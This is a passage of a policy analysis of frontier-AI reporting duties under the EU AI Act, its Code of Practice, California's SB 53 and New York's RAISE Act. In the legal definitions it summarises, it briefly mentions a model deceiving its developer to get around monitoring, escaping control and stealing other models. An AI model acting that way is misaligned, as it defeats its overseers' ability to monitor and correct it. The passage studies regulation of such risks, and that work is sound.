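President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, when the rule was still a proposal. A November 2024 copy of AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as unfinished, and the department never issued a final version. Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could probably propose a similar rule as long as Congress keeps that law in force.

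### China's filing before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, regulate the services that people use. Article 17 requires a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if it offers a generative AI service able to shape public opinion or mobilise the public. This rule covers chatbots for the general public, whose providers file before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes the names of services that have completed the filing.

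A company cannot lawfully open its service to the public without filing, so the regulator can ask for changes when the company most wants a quick answer. The company also has a much stronger reason to file than a developer in Europe, who faces the prospect of a fine but can release a model while the Commission is still considering a notice.

But the Chinese authorities learn about a model late. The measures exempt companies that research and develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a frontier model and use it internally without filing anything. There is no compute threshold above which it must notify the regulator. The measures also focus heavily on training data and on what the service may say, including a duty to uphold "core socialist values". A service could meet those requirements even if its underlying model were dangerously good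 at, say, finding software vulnerabilities.

### What an early notice is worth

In the EU, the main benefit of notification is that it gives the AI Office time to prepare before a model is released. If the developer in the worked example notifies the Office 16 days before its 90-day training run and then spends two months on post-training and tests, the Office has about five and a half months' warning. It can use that time to find evaluators with the right expertise, decide what to ask, and learn whether the developer plans to publish the weights. Publishing them could make the Act harder to enforce, according to recital 112.

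The compute figure also helps the AI Office decide which models to examine first. A model at 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP deserves attention before one at 1.2 × 10^25, but the figure is little help in choosing between models with similar figures. The American scheme would have gone further by letting the bureau ask for red-team results in the same exchange, although a developer would have no results for a model it had not yet trained.

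If the example developer waited until the day of release to notify the AI Office, the Office would get a more accurate compute figure than an earlier notice would have given, but it would lose months of preparation time.

### Models that escape the duty

The EU's duty to notify is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Read literally, this could allow a developer to argue that a half-trained model is not yet a general-purpose model, so there is nothing to notify. The Commission, however, treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run. That seems the better reading, since recital 112 would make little sense if the duty began only at release, though only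 the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Whether notice is due before release matters little to a developer that plans to release its model in Europe, because notifying takes little effort and will be required anyway. It matters more to a company that plans to use a model only internally. The European Commission's FAQ says that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that approves loan applications from Europeans would qualify. It is less clear whether a model that only helps its developer's engineers build the next model would. Recital 97 of the Act exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect anyone's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Both a company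 claiming the exemption and the AI Office disputing it could therefore cite the recital.

Paul, Weiss notes that a developer outside the EU can also avoid being treated as the provider if it clearly and unequivocally excludes its model from the EU market. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company becomes the provider. It would then presumably have to notify the Commission about a model it did not train and whose training compute it may not know.

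The American rule would have closed most of these gaps for American companies, because the training run itself triggered it, regardless of whether or where the company intended to release the model. The rule also covered foreign branches of US companies and anyone located in the United States. But it counted operations in a single training run, whereas the EU counts the cumulative total, so a company might have stayed below the threshold by splitting its training into two runs of 8 × 10^25 operations.

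### The arguments for and against

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argue for much wider reporting than Article 52 requires. They say governments cannot write sensible rules for a technology without information about it, and point out that early drafts of the AI Act did not address general-purpose models. By comparison, aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. Reporting could also improve developers' behaviour, since a developer that has to report its safety tests has less to gain from rushing them.

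Under their proposal, developers would report details of upcoming training runs, including the model's architecture, data, training objectives and compute. They would also report dangerous capabilities, safety incidents and near misses. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of development. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that submitted reports themselves. Three of the ten authors did this work at Google DeepMind, so at least some people in the industry thought the idea workable.

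The burden of reporting is a weak objection to a notice like the EU's, because the developer needs the compute figure to plan its training anyway. The American scheme's 5,000 hours were a more serious demand, though still small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The objection will become stronger if training gets cheaper and a fixed threshold starts to cover smaller companies.

A better objection is that the information could leak. Details of a planned training run would reveal something about a company's strategy to rivals, and a list of clusters and of who holds which weights would help a foreign intelligence service. The Commerce Department called the information extremely sensitive and asked the public for advice on how to store it. The Defense Production Act would have barred officials from publishing it unless the president found that secrecy harmed national defence,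 but it would not have prevented theft. Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting the most dangerous details to a few agencies. Collecting less also helps, which is a clear advantage of the EU's short notice, since someone who stole it would learn only a number and a method.

Kolt and colleagues also worry that a duty to report the results of safety tests could deter developers from testing rigorously. They propose a safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that report in good faith. A notice based on compute largely avoids the problem, because a developer can hardly avoid knowing how many chips it used to train a model, even if it chooses not to test whether the model could design a pathogen.

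A government may also lack the staff to understand the information it receives, or the power to act on it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more funding and expertise. Until a regulator has both, there is little point in asking for long reports, but even a small office can read a one-page notice and note the release date.

A notice tells officials more when it comes from a developer that few people are watching. Everybody knows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training their next models, so their notices add less, though they do provide a compute figure and the method behind it, which rumours seldom include. A little-known developer may also be the most likely to miss its deadline, through ignorance or on purpose, and the Commission would then need some other way to find the model.

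## Writing technical documentation and model reports

The AI Office learns from an Article 52 notice how much compute a developer has used or plans to use. Officials have to read longer documents to find out how the developer built the model, what the model can do and why the developer thinks it is safe to release. The developer writes nearly all of these documents itself. It sends some to the AI Office by a fixed date without being asked, and keeps others on file until the AI Office requests them. Officials notice if a report due at release does not arrive, but a file they have never requested could be years out of date or missing without their knowing.

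### The file that stays with the developer

*Article 53* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires every developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the model's training and testing, including the evaluation results. The developer gives it on request to the AI Office or to the national authorities, which supervise most other AI products.

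Annex XI to the Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. For every general-purpose model, the developer must describe the architecture, the training process and the data, and give figures for training compute, training time and energy use. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also describe in detail its evaluations, including the criteria, metrics and results, and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful or unintended behaviour.

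Article 53 also requires a public summary of the content used for training. In August 2026 the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published one, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Anyone could see that these summaries were missing because they had to be public, but officials cannot detect a missing technical file this way.

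Developers need not write the technical file for a model if they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. This exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify as free and open-source if it bans commercial use or requires a separate licence once a product passes a certain number of users.

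This exemption cannot apply to the developer in the worked example, but it leaves a gap in the rules below the threshold. Under the guidelines' interpretation of the Act, a very efficient developer that matches frontier models using 8 × 10^24 FLOP already has no duty to notify the AI Office. If it published the weights, it would be exempt from the technical file too, though the AI Office could at least download the model and test it.

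### Who may see the compute figure

Developers that sign the Code of Practice record most of this information in a standard template, the *Model Documentation Form*. The *Transparency Chapter of the Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) describes the form as a way to collect in one place the information that Article 53 and its annexes require. Signatories keep the documentation for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

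Each field is marked for the AI Office, for national authorities, or for companies that build products on the model. The table shows what each recipient would see for the model in the worked example.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Nothing |
| Training time | 90 days, 4.5 million chip-days | Range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
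| Parameters | 1.0 × 10^12 | 500 billion to 1 trillion | 500 billion to 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 2.6 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^13 | Nothing |
| Energy for training | 7.6 × 10^4 MWh | 7.6 × 10^4 MWh | Nothing |
| Compute to generate 100,000 tokens | 2.0 × 10^17 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^17 FLOP | Nothing |

The energy figure is based on an assumed draw of 700 watts for each of the 50,000 chips and excludes cooling. A developer that rents its chips may not know the figure, in which case it can enter "N/A" but should name the information it lacks.

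National authorities see only the order of magnitude of a model's training compute, so from a figure of "10^25" they cannot tell whether the model is just above the EU's threshold or used several times as much compute. They must request even this figure through the AI Office. In each request, they must state the legal basis and purpose, and they may ask only for the items strictly necessary for their task.

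The AI Office receives enough information to check a developer's reported compute. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, 4.5 million chip-days could deliver at most 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, so a reported total of 1.6 × 10^26 implies a utilisation of about 40%, which is normal. If the developer had reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the same chips, the implied utilisation would be about 2%, and officials would have reason to ask for an explanation. Officials can also estimate the total as 6 × parameters × tokens, but this doesn't work for a mixture-of-experts model, because the estimate requires the number of active parameters and the form records total parameters. Officials could correct the result only if the developer had given the active number elsewhere.

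Because all these figures come from the same company, their agreement is better evidence against careless errors than against deliberate ones. Companies may also calculate them differently. Article 53 lets the Commission set a common method for measuring compute and energy through a delegated act, and until it does, each developer describes its own.

The form is much weaker on capabilities. It has no field for benchmark scores or other test results, even though Article 53 includes evaluation results in the documentation. The nearest entries are the intended uses and the kinds of input and output. The recommended length is only 20 words for the description of the architecture and 400 for the training process. The field for computation during use is a useful addition, since training compute leaves this out. But the field covers only the computation needed for one fixed task, and officials would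 also need to know how much better the model gets when it computes for longer.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) fills most of this gap for models with systemic risk. Signatories keep a detailed description of the model's architecture, its safeguards, and their evaluations and results for at least ten years after release. They must also be able to show how they made their key decisions about risk. They may compile this evidence after the AI Office asks for it, so some of it could be reconstructed by people who already know what the regulator is interested in.

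### The Framework, an early forecast

Signatories send the AI Office two kinds of document without being asked. They send the Safety and Security Framework first, which describes how the company manages the risks of all its most advanced models. It defines risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability, and the safeguards the company would need at each tier. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

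A signatory must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the Framework. In the worked example, the developer sends its notice 16 days before training starts. If this is its first such model, it must approve the Framework by day 12 of the training run and give it to the AI Office by about day 19, when the model is a fifth of the way through its main training.

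The tier forecast is probably the most useful part of the Framework for a regulator trying to prepare. Unlike a notice, it contains information about dangerous capabilities. For example, a company might forecast a 50% chance that within nine months it will have a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon. The company may express the forecast as a range or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. Each company defines its own tiers, so officials cannot directly compare forecasts from different companies.

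### The Model Report

The Model Report covers a single model and contains far more evidence. The developer describes the model and its versions, how it trained the model, and how it intends the model to behave. This description includes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message. The report also covers how people have used the model so far, and whether the company uses it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office can learn about internal use from this report, but only once the developer is ready to release the model.

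The core of the report is the evidence on risk, which has to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, the developer describes the tasks, the scoring, and the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that testers used to get the model's best performance. It compares the scores with human performance where it can, and across model versions and test conditions. It also compares the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when fully elicited. These details matter because a score of 40% with no tools and one attempt means something very different from 40% after a month of expert effort.

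The report also has to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who reads them might find that the model failed a hacking task because its software tools crashed, which would make the low score misleading. But if crashes spoiled one run in twenty, five samples would have only about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of including a spoiled run. It would take 59 samples to raise that chance to 95%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer has to add any run that materially affects its understanding of a risk.

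Next the developer explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable enough to proceed, what safety margin it left, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. These conditions seem especially valuable. If a developer writes that its case depends on the model being unable to plan a laboratory procedure, officials know to worry if the model is later found to be able to, and the developer has to update the report.

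In the report, the developer outlines the techniques and resources it intends to use over the next six months, how its coming models may differ in capability, and which new safeguards it plans. It also reports developments that affect the wider risks, such as a new scaling law. A scaling law is a regular relationship between a model's performance and inputs such as compute or data. If a developer discovered a form of post-training that needed little compute but brought large and predictable gains, the AI Office could learn that training compute had become a worse guide to capability in time to adjust its priorities.

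Such a discovery might also be one of the company's most valuable secrets. The Code requires only a high-level description of future plans and treats them as subject to change, so a cautious company could write a paragraph that commits it to very little. The Act's confidentiality rules cover the whole report but may not reassure a company that fears a leak.

### When the report arrives

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it releases the model. In the worked example, the release is on about day 150, so the AI Office might not get the full test results until then, months after the notice.

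To make releases easier, the Code lets a signatory delay the report by up to a further 15 business days (three weeks) if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The signatory must promptly send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any new information about the wider risks, but can leave out the full evaluation results and the samples. Officials could therefore be without most of the evidence for the signatory's reasoning for three weeks while customers are already using the model.

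One argument for this arrangement is that developers often test until shortly before release, so a deadline several weeks earlier would either produce a report on an unfinished version or delay every release by the same period. An earlier deadline would also move the Code closer to a licensing system, which the Act does not set up. Still, a short draft two weeks before release would have given the AI Office a chance to raise any obvious problem, with little burden on anyone.

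After release, the developer must update the report if it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because it has given the model new tools or let it compute for longer. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before customers get the new version. It must also send an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

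### Developers that do not sign

In July 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign the Code, as UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) reports. Developers that don't sign still have to comply with Articles 53 and 55. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A developer that has not signed the Code has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses (Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*).

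The Commission's guidelines suggest that the developer do a gap analysis, going through the measures in the Code and explaining what it does instead of each one. The developer would have to report its measures to the AI Office, which might also ask for access to its models more often.

The AI Office loses a fixed delivery date for non-signatories' evaluation results, because the Act itself sets none. The Act also does not mention five random samples. According to the guidelines, the AI Office expects developers of the most advanced models to report proactively, but guidelines are not binding, so officials may have to ask for each piece of information.

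Signatories can use the Code as a convenient way to demonstrate compliance, although the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence. UGGC Avocats writes that signatories benefit from a presumption of compliance, but Article 53 gives that presumption only to developers that follow European harmonised standards.

### California's public reports

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), relies much more on what developers tell the public. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

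A large developer, with revenue above $500 million, must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its published safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

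The list of contents, also set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, does not include training compute. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not expressly give any state agency the power to demand that version.

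California has a separate, confidential channel for models that developers use only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. State officials may therefore read about the dangers of an unreleased model before the AI Office gets a Model Report on it. But they receive only a summary of the developer's own assessment, and the law does not prescribe how detailed the assessment or the summary should be.

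Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California defines these incidents narrowly. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not count if nobody was hurt, whereas a signatory to the EU's Code would have to report such a breach within five days. California's definition does include a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

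The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.005% of revenue per violation, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%, or $600 million. The penalty does not apply to smaller frontier developers, so a well-funded laboratory with no product could skip its transparency report without risking a fine under this provision.

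The Office of Emergency Services can receive and review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to ask developers follow-up questions. It can make rules only to accept equivalent federal incident rules in place of the state's. If the Attorney General sued, the state could seek documents under the ordinary rules of litigation, but presumably only after something had gone wrong.

### New York's version

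New York's governor signed the first RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. Both laws require the same contents in a transparency report, and neither requires developers to include training compute.

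The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) differs from California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they establish that it happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it did. In California, a large developer that does not want to report on internal use every three months can set its own timetable, but in New York the state must agree to the alternative. New York's penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. New York also requires the published framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires it to describe only how the company approaches each one.

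*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* places New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can ask for more information than its Californian counterpart. It may consider additional reporting requirements through rules, and the law's examples include information after an incident and direct delivery of safety frameworks. The office also decides what goes into the disclosure statement that large developers must file, which must at least name the developer's main owners and a contact person for official inquiries.

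The office might be able to use these powers to require a compute figure, or the full results behind a published summary. A developer might object that the legislature meant the statement to cover only ownership and contact details, and a court might have to decide. A general rule also takes time to write and applies to every developer, so it is poorly suited to getting information from one company about one model.

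### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, both state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 sought a single national AI policy and discouraged state regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53. But an executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, which would take an act of Congress or a federal rule made under one.

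Congress does not appear to have passed such an act by late 2026. In September, leading AI executives met the president in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. California, by contrast, published recommendations on 18 November for further safety legislation, including continuing oversight of developers, to close what it calls a federal "gap", as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. Companies therefore have to plan for SB 53 as it stands, but it would be risky for them to assume it will stay the same for the next ten years.

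### What a public report can leave out

If the developer in the worked example is large and releases its model in California, it can put the required information in a system card, a public document describing a model's testing and safeguards. The law encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum, and they do publish much more. The minimum still matters because it is all that a reluctant company has to provide.

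Half a page would cover the release date, languages, intended uses and other basic facts. The risk summary might then state that the company tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the model stayed below the threshold in the company's framework. It might also state that one outside evaluator took part and that the company completed the framework's other steps.

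A reader could infer only a lower limit on compute. The company published the report because its model counts as a frontier model, so the model must have used more than 10^26 operations. The reader could not tell whether it used 1.6 or 9 times that amount. In the EU, the figure would be available to two significant digits to the AI Office, but not to the public.

The reader would know what the company concluded about the model's capabilities but very little about how it reached that conclusion. The summary could omit the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model had, and whether the testers switched off its safeguards.

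These details can change whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose the company's threshold is a 50% success rate on a set of laboratory-planning tasks, and the model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. With a single attempt, it scores about 10%, well below the threshold. With ten independent attempts, its chance of solving each task at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, which is above the threshold. A company could honestly report either score, but which one matters depends on the user. Someone who can recognise a correct plan would benefit from ten attempts, while a novice who cannot tell good plans from bad ones would have a success rate closer to 10%.

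A Model Report should show the AI Office how a model's score changes with the number of attempts allowed, because the developer has to explain how it scored the test and how results varied between settings. But if the developer never ran the test with ten attempts, it has no score for that setting to report.

### Letting developers choose the tests

In both California and the EU, the developer decides which tests to run, how rigorous to make them and how to describe the results. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the Californian politician Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has objected to letting the industry "grade its own homework". The complaint is fair, but there are decent reasons for the arrangement. Developers know their models best, and they can adapt a test when a new ability appears. Tests fixed in law would soon be out of date, and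 companies could train their models to pass them.

The EU's Code narrows the choice by requiring signatories to use methods that are at least state of the art and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It also specifies some risks that every signatory must assess. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission's list of large-scale harms developers must address includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

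Within those limits, a lot still depends on how developers interpret words such as "relevant" and "appropriate". A developer has to report all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, but it makes the first judgment about which results are relevant. If it runs 20 versions of a test and considers 15 of them flawed, officials may see only five scores. Some of those exclusions would be sound, since test software often has bugs. Officials could judge the exclusions better if the developer also listed the results it had set aside, with a sentence on each.

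SB 53 leaves more to the developer. The summaries cover the company's assessments under its own framework, so a danger that the framework leaves out need not appear in them. The law also penalises a large developer for breaking its framework. This is sensible, since the promises in it would otherwise mean little, but it gives company lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague, because it is much harder to sue a company for breaking a commitment to "appropriate testing" than for breaking a commitment to 500 hours of expert red-teaming.

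The wording of results is another weak point. California and New York both forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that wrote "the model stayed below our threshold" after testing it with one attempt per task would probably avoid liability, because the sentence is true and single-attempt testing is common. The state would need to know about the model's score with ten attempts to show that the statement was misleading.

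Outside evaluators reduce this problem if they can publish what they find. A signatory to the EU's Code that uses no outside evaluators has to explain why it qualified for an exception. A signatory that does use them has to attach any available reports, and the evaluators keep control over whether those reports are published. California only requires a developer to state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so a developer could comply by stating that none did. The state passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes.

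## Requesting information from a developer

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand most information relevant to whether a developer complies with the Act. For example, if a developer publishes only a single-attempt score, the Office can demand any ten-attempt score the developer also has. The Office first used this power in August 2026, when it sent questions to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Californian officials have no AI-specific power to ask for such a score.

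### Dialogue before a formal request

Article 91 allows the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it sends a request. The dialogue is optional, and the article doesn't set rules for it. By August 2026 the AI Office had spent a year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it clarifies questions with developers and presses them to improve how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and adds that the AI Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

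Before drafting a request, officials can use a dialogue with the developer to find out how it organises its testing and whether the documents they want exist. However, the fines for wrong answers appear to cover only replies to formal requests. A developer that gave a vague account of its tests in a meeting would probably not risk a fine, but the same account in reply to a formal request could count as incomplete.

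Taking part in the dialogues also seems to make a formal request less likely. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview that some developers had received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic received requests even though they had been talking to the Commission all summer.

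### What a request contains

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation that developers have to write, or for any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The wording suggests that officials have to show necessity only for the additional information, so they should be able to ask for the documentation without much justification.

If the AI Office wanted to know more about the laboratory-planning test that the developer in the worked example used, it would send a request citing Article 91 as the legal basis. It might give the purpose as checking whether the developer had properly evaluated a model with systemic risk. It could ask for the score on every version of the test, the number of attempts allowed, the tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on. It would also have to set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong or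 incomplete reply. The stated purpose gives the developer some protection, because the developer can object to unrelated questions, such as one about its pricing plans.

Article 91 lets the Commission set the deadline for a reply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for investigations, starts the period on the next working day. A developer can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline, and the Commission then considers whether a delay would harm the investigation. Developers must reply digitally with a qualified electronic signature. A file that the Commission cannot open counts as never received, but the developer gets a chance to resend it.

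The developer or its representative must reply through someone authorised to act for the company. Lawyers may send the answer, but the company remains fully responsible if it is wrong. The article covers nobody else, so the Commission cannot use it to question the cloud company that rented out the chips, an outside evaluator or a former employee. Officials can still approach them informally.

The Commission can request information without suspecting a breach and before opening formal proceedings. A request also restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine. If a developer gave a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission would normally have until October 2031 to fine it. A further request about the matter in October 2030 would extend that deadline to October 2035. Repeated requests cannot extend the period beyond ten years in total, not counting any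 time the case spends before the Court of Justice.

The Commission can also send a request on behalf of its scientific panel. The panel has to substantiate its need, and the information has to be necessary and proportionate for the panel's own tasks, such as warning of systemic risks. This test differs from whether the information is necessary to judge one developer's compliance, so the panel might obtain information that officials would struggle to justify requesting for themselves, such as figures from several companies on how much each stage of post-training improved their models.

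### Fines for silence and for wrong answers

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101* in the European Commission's consolidated text. This maximum applies whether the developer breaks the Act's rules on models, ignores a request for information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest mistake by a careful company should not lead to a fine.

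The €15 million maximum applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could face a fine of 15% of its turnover.

Article 101 sets no lower maximum fine for refusing to answer, although some commentary gives one. Christoph, for example, puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. That figure probably comes from the rules on AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Mondaq explains that under Article 99(5), the 1% maximum applies to providers of AI systems that give misleading information to the authorities.

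The maximum fine for refusing an information request affects a developer's incentive to answer. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion has broken the Act and holds a document that proves it. If the maximum for refusing were 1%, the company could withhold the document and risk €200 million, or hand it over and risk €600 million. Under the actual rule, refusing carries the same maximum as the breach, so withholding the document would not reduce the maximum fine the company faces. The company might still refuse if it thought the Commission would impose a much smaller fine for refusing than for the breach, but nobody can know whether it would until the Commission has decided some cases.

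The Commission has less power to hurry a slow developer. For AI systems, Article 75c of the Act provides for penalties for each day a company fails to comply with a binding information request, up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Article 101, which covers models, mentions periodic penalties in explaining how to set the amount, but it expressly empowers the Commission to impose only ordinary fines. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. A developer that wanted to keep test results from officials until after a launch might risk a fine to gain that time.

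### The first requests

Reports differ on when the AI Office sent its first requests. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, gives 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the companies already had the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August and quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*.

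The AI Office sent one set of questions to companies with the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital, it asked how they protected their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by other AI systems. It also asked what access they gave outside evaluators, what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. The Commission sent guidance with the questions on how companies should arrange outside evaluations, Virkkunen said in TVN24's Polish news report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

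The other set, on copyright, went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Mondaq reports that there were more than 30 of these companies and that they had also stayed out of the informal dialogues. Its figure may be too high, because in early October Virkkunen counted about 20 companies in the copyright group and about 10 in the safety group, or about 30 in total. Mätzler says that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, so some companies may have answered on both subjects.

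The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to *KI-Angriffe*, a report by the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung.

These accounts mention no questions about training compute and no requests for scores on a particular capability. The AI Office may already have had the compute figures from notifications. The questions on outside evaluation could still produce evidence about capabilities, since evaluators usually base their recommendations on something the model did in a test. But the AI Office seems to have used its first requests mainly to learn how companies look after their models. That is a sensible place to start because officials can ask about it without knowing much about any particular model.

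As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any of the answers or announced formal proceedings or a fine. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to give details of what companies had handed over, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. In September, the Commission said it was assessing recent security improvements at AI companies, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Mondaq expects the Commission to send more requests, and to evaluate models where the answers prove insufficient.

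### Why "simple request" is misleading

Mätzler reports that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information", which in EU law can mean that a company need not answer. Under the rules for AI systems in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the AI Office can ask for information by simple request or by decision. A company must answer a decision but may ignore a simple request. If it does reply to a simple request, its answer must be correct and not misleading.

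Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction. The developer "shall supply" the information and can be fined under Article 101 if it does not. The title of the August requests was therefore probably borrowed from other procedures. A developer that took it literally and did not reply would have risked a fine of up to the 3% maximum. The dpa report also describes the requests as binding.

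The Commission used the two-step version with Microsoft in 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms and search engines. On 14 March it asked Microsoft about the risks of the generative AI features in its search engine Bing. The risks included false answers, the viral spread of deepfakes, and automated manipulation that could mislead voters before the European Parliament elections in June. Microsoft replied but left out internal documents and data that the Commission wanted.

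On 17 May the Commission made a second request, by decision, and gave Microsoft until 27 May to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024). The Commission said it suspected that Bing might have broken the law. If Microsoft missed the deadline, it could be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover and face further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

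The binding request came 64 days after the first one and had a deadline of ten days. The developer in the worked example releases its model about 60 days after the main training run, so with the same delay, a question sent on the last day of that run might still not have a full answer at release. Under Article 91, the Commission can avoid most of this delay because its first request is already binding. It may still choose to start with a milder request and then repeat the question in firmer terms, as it did with Microsoft.

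### The incidents of summer 2026

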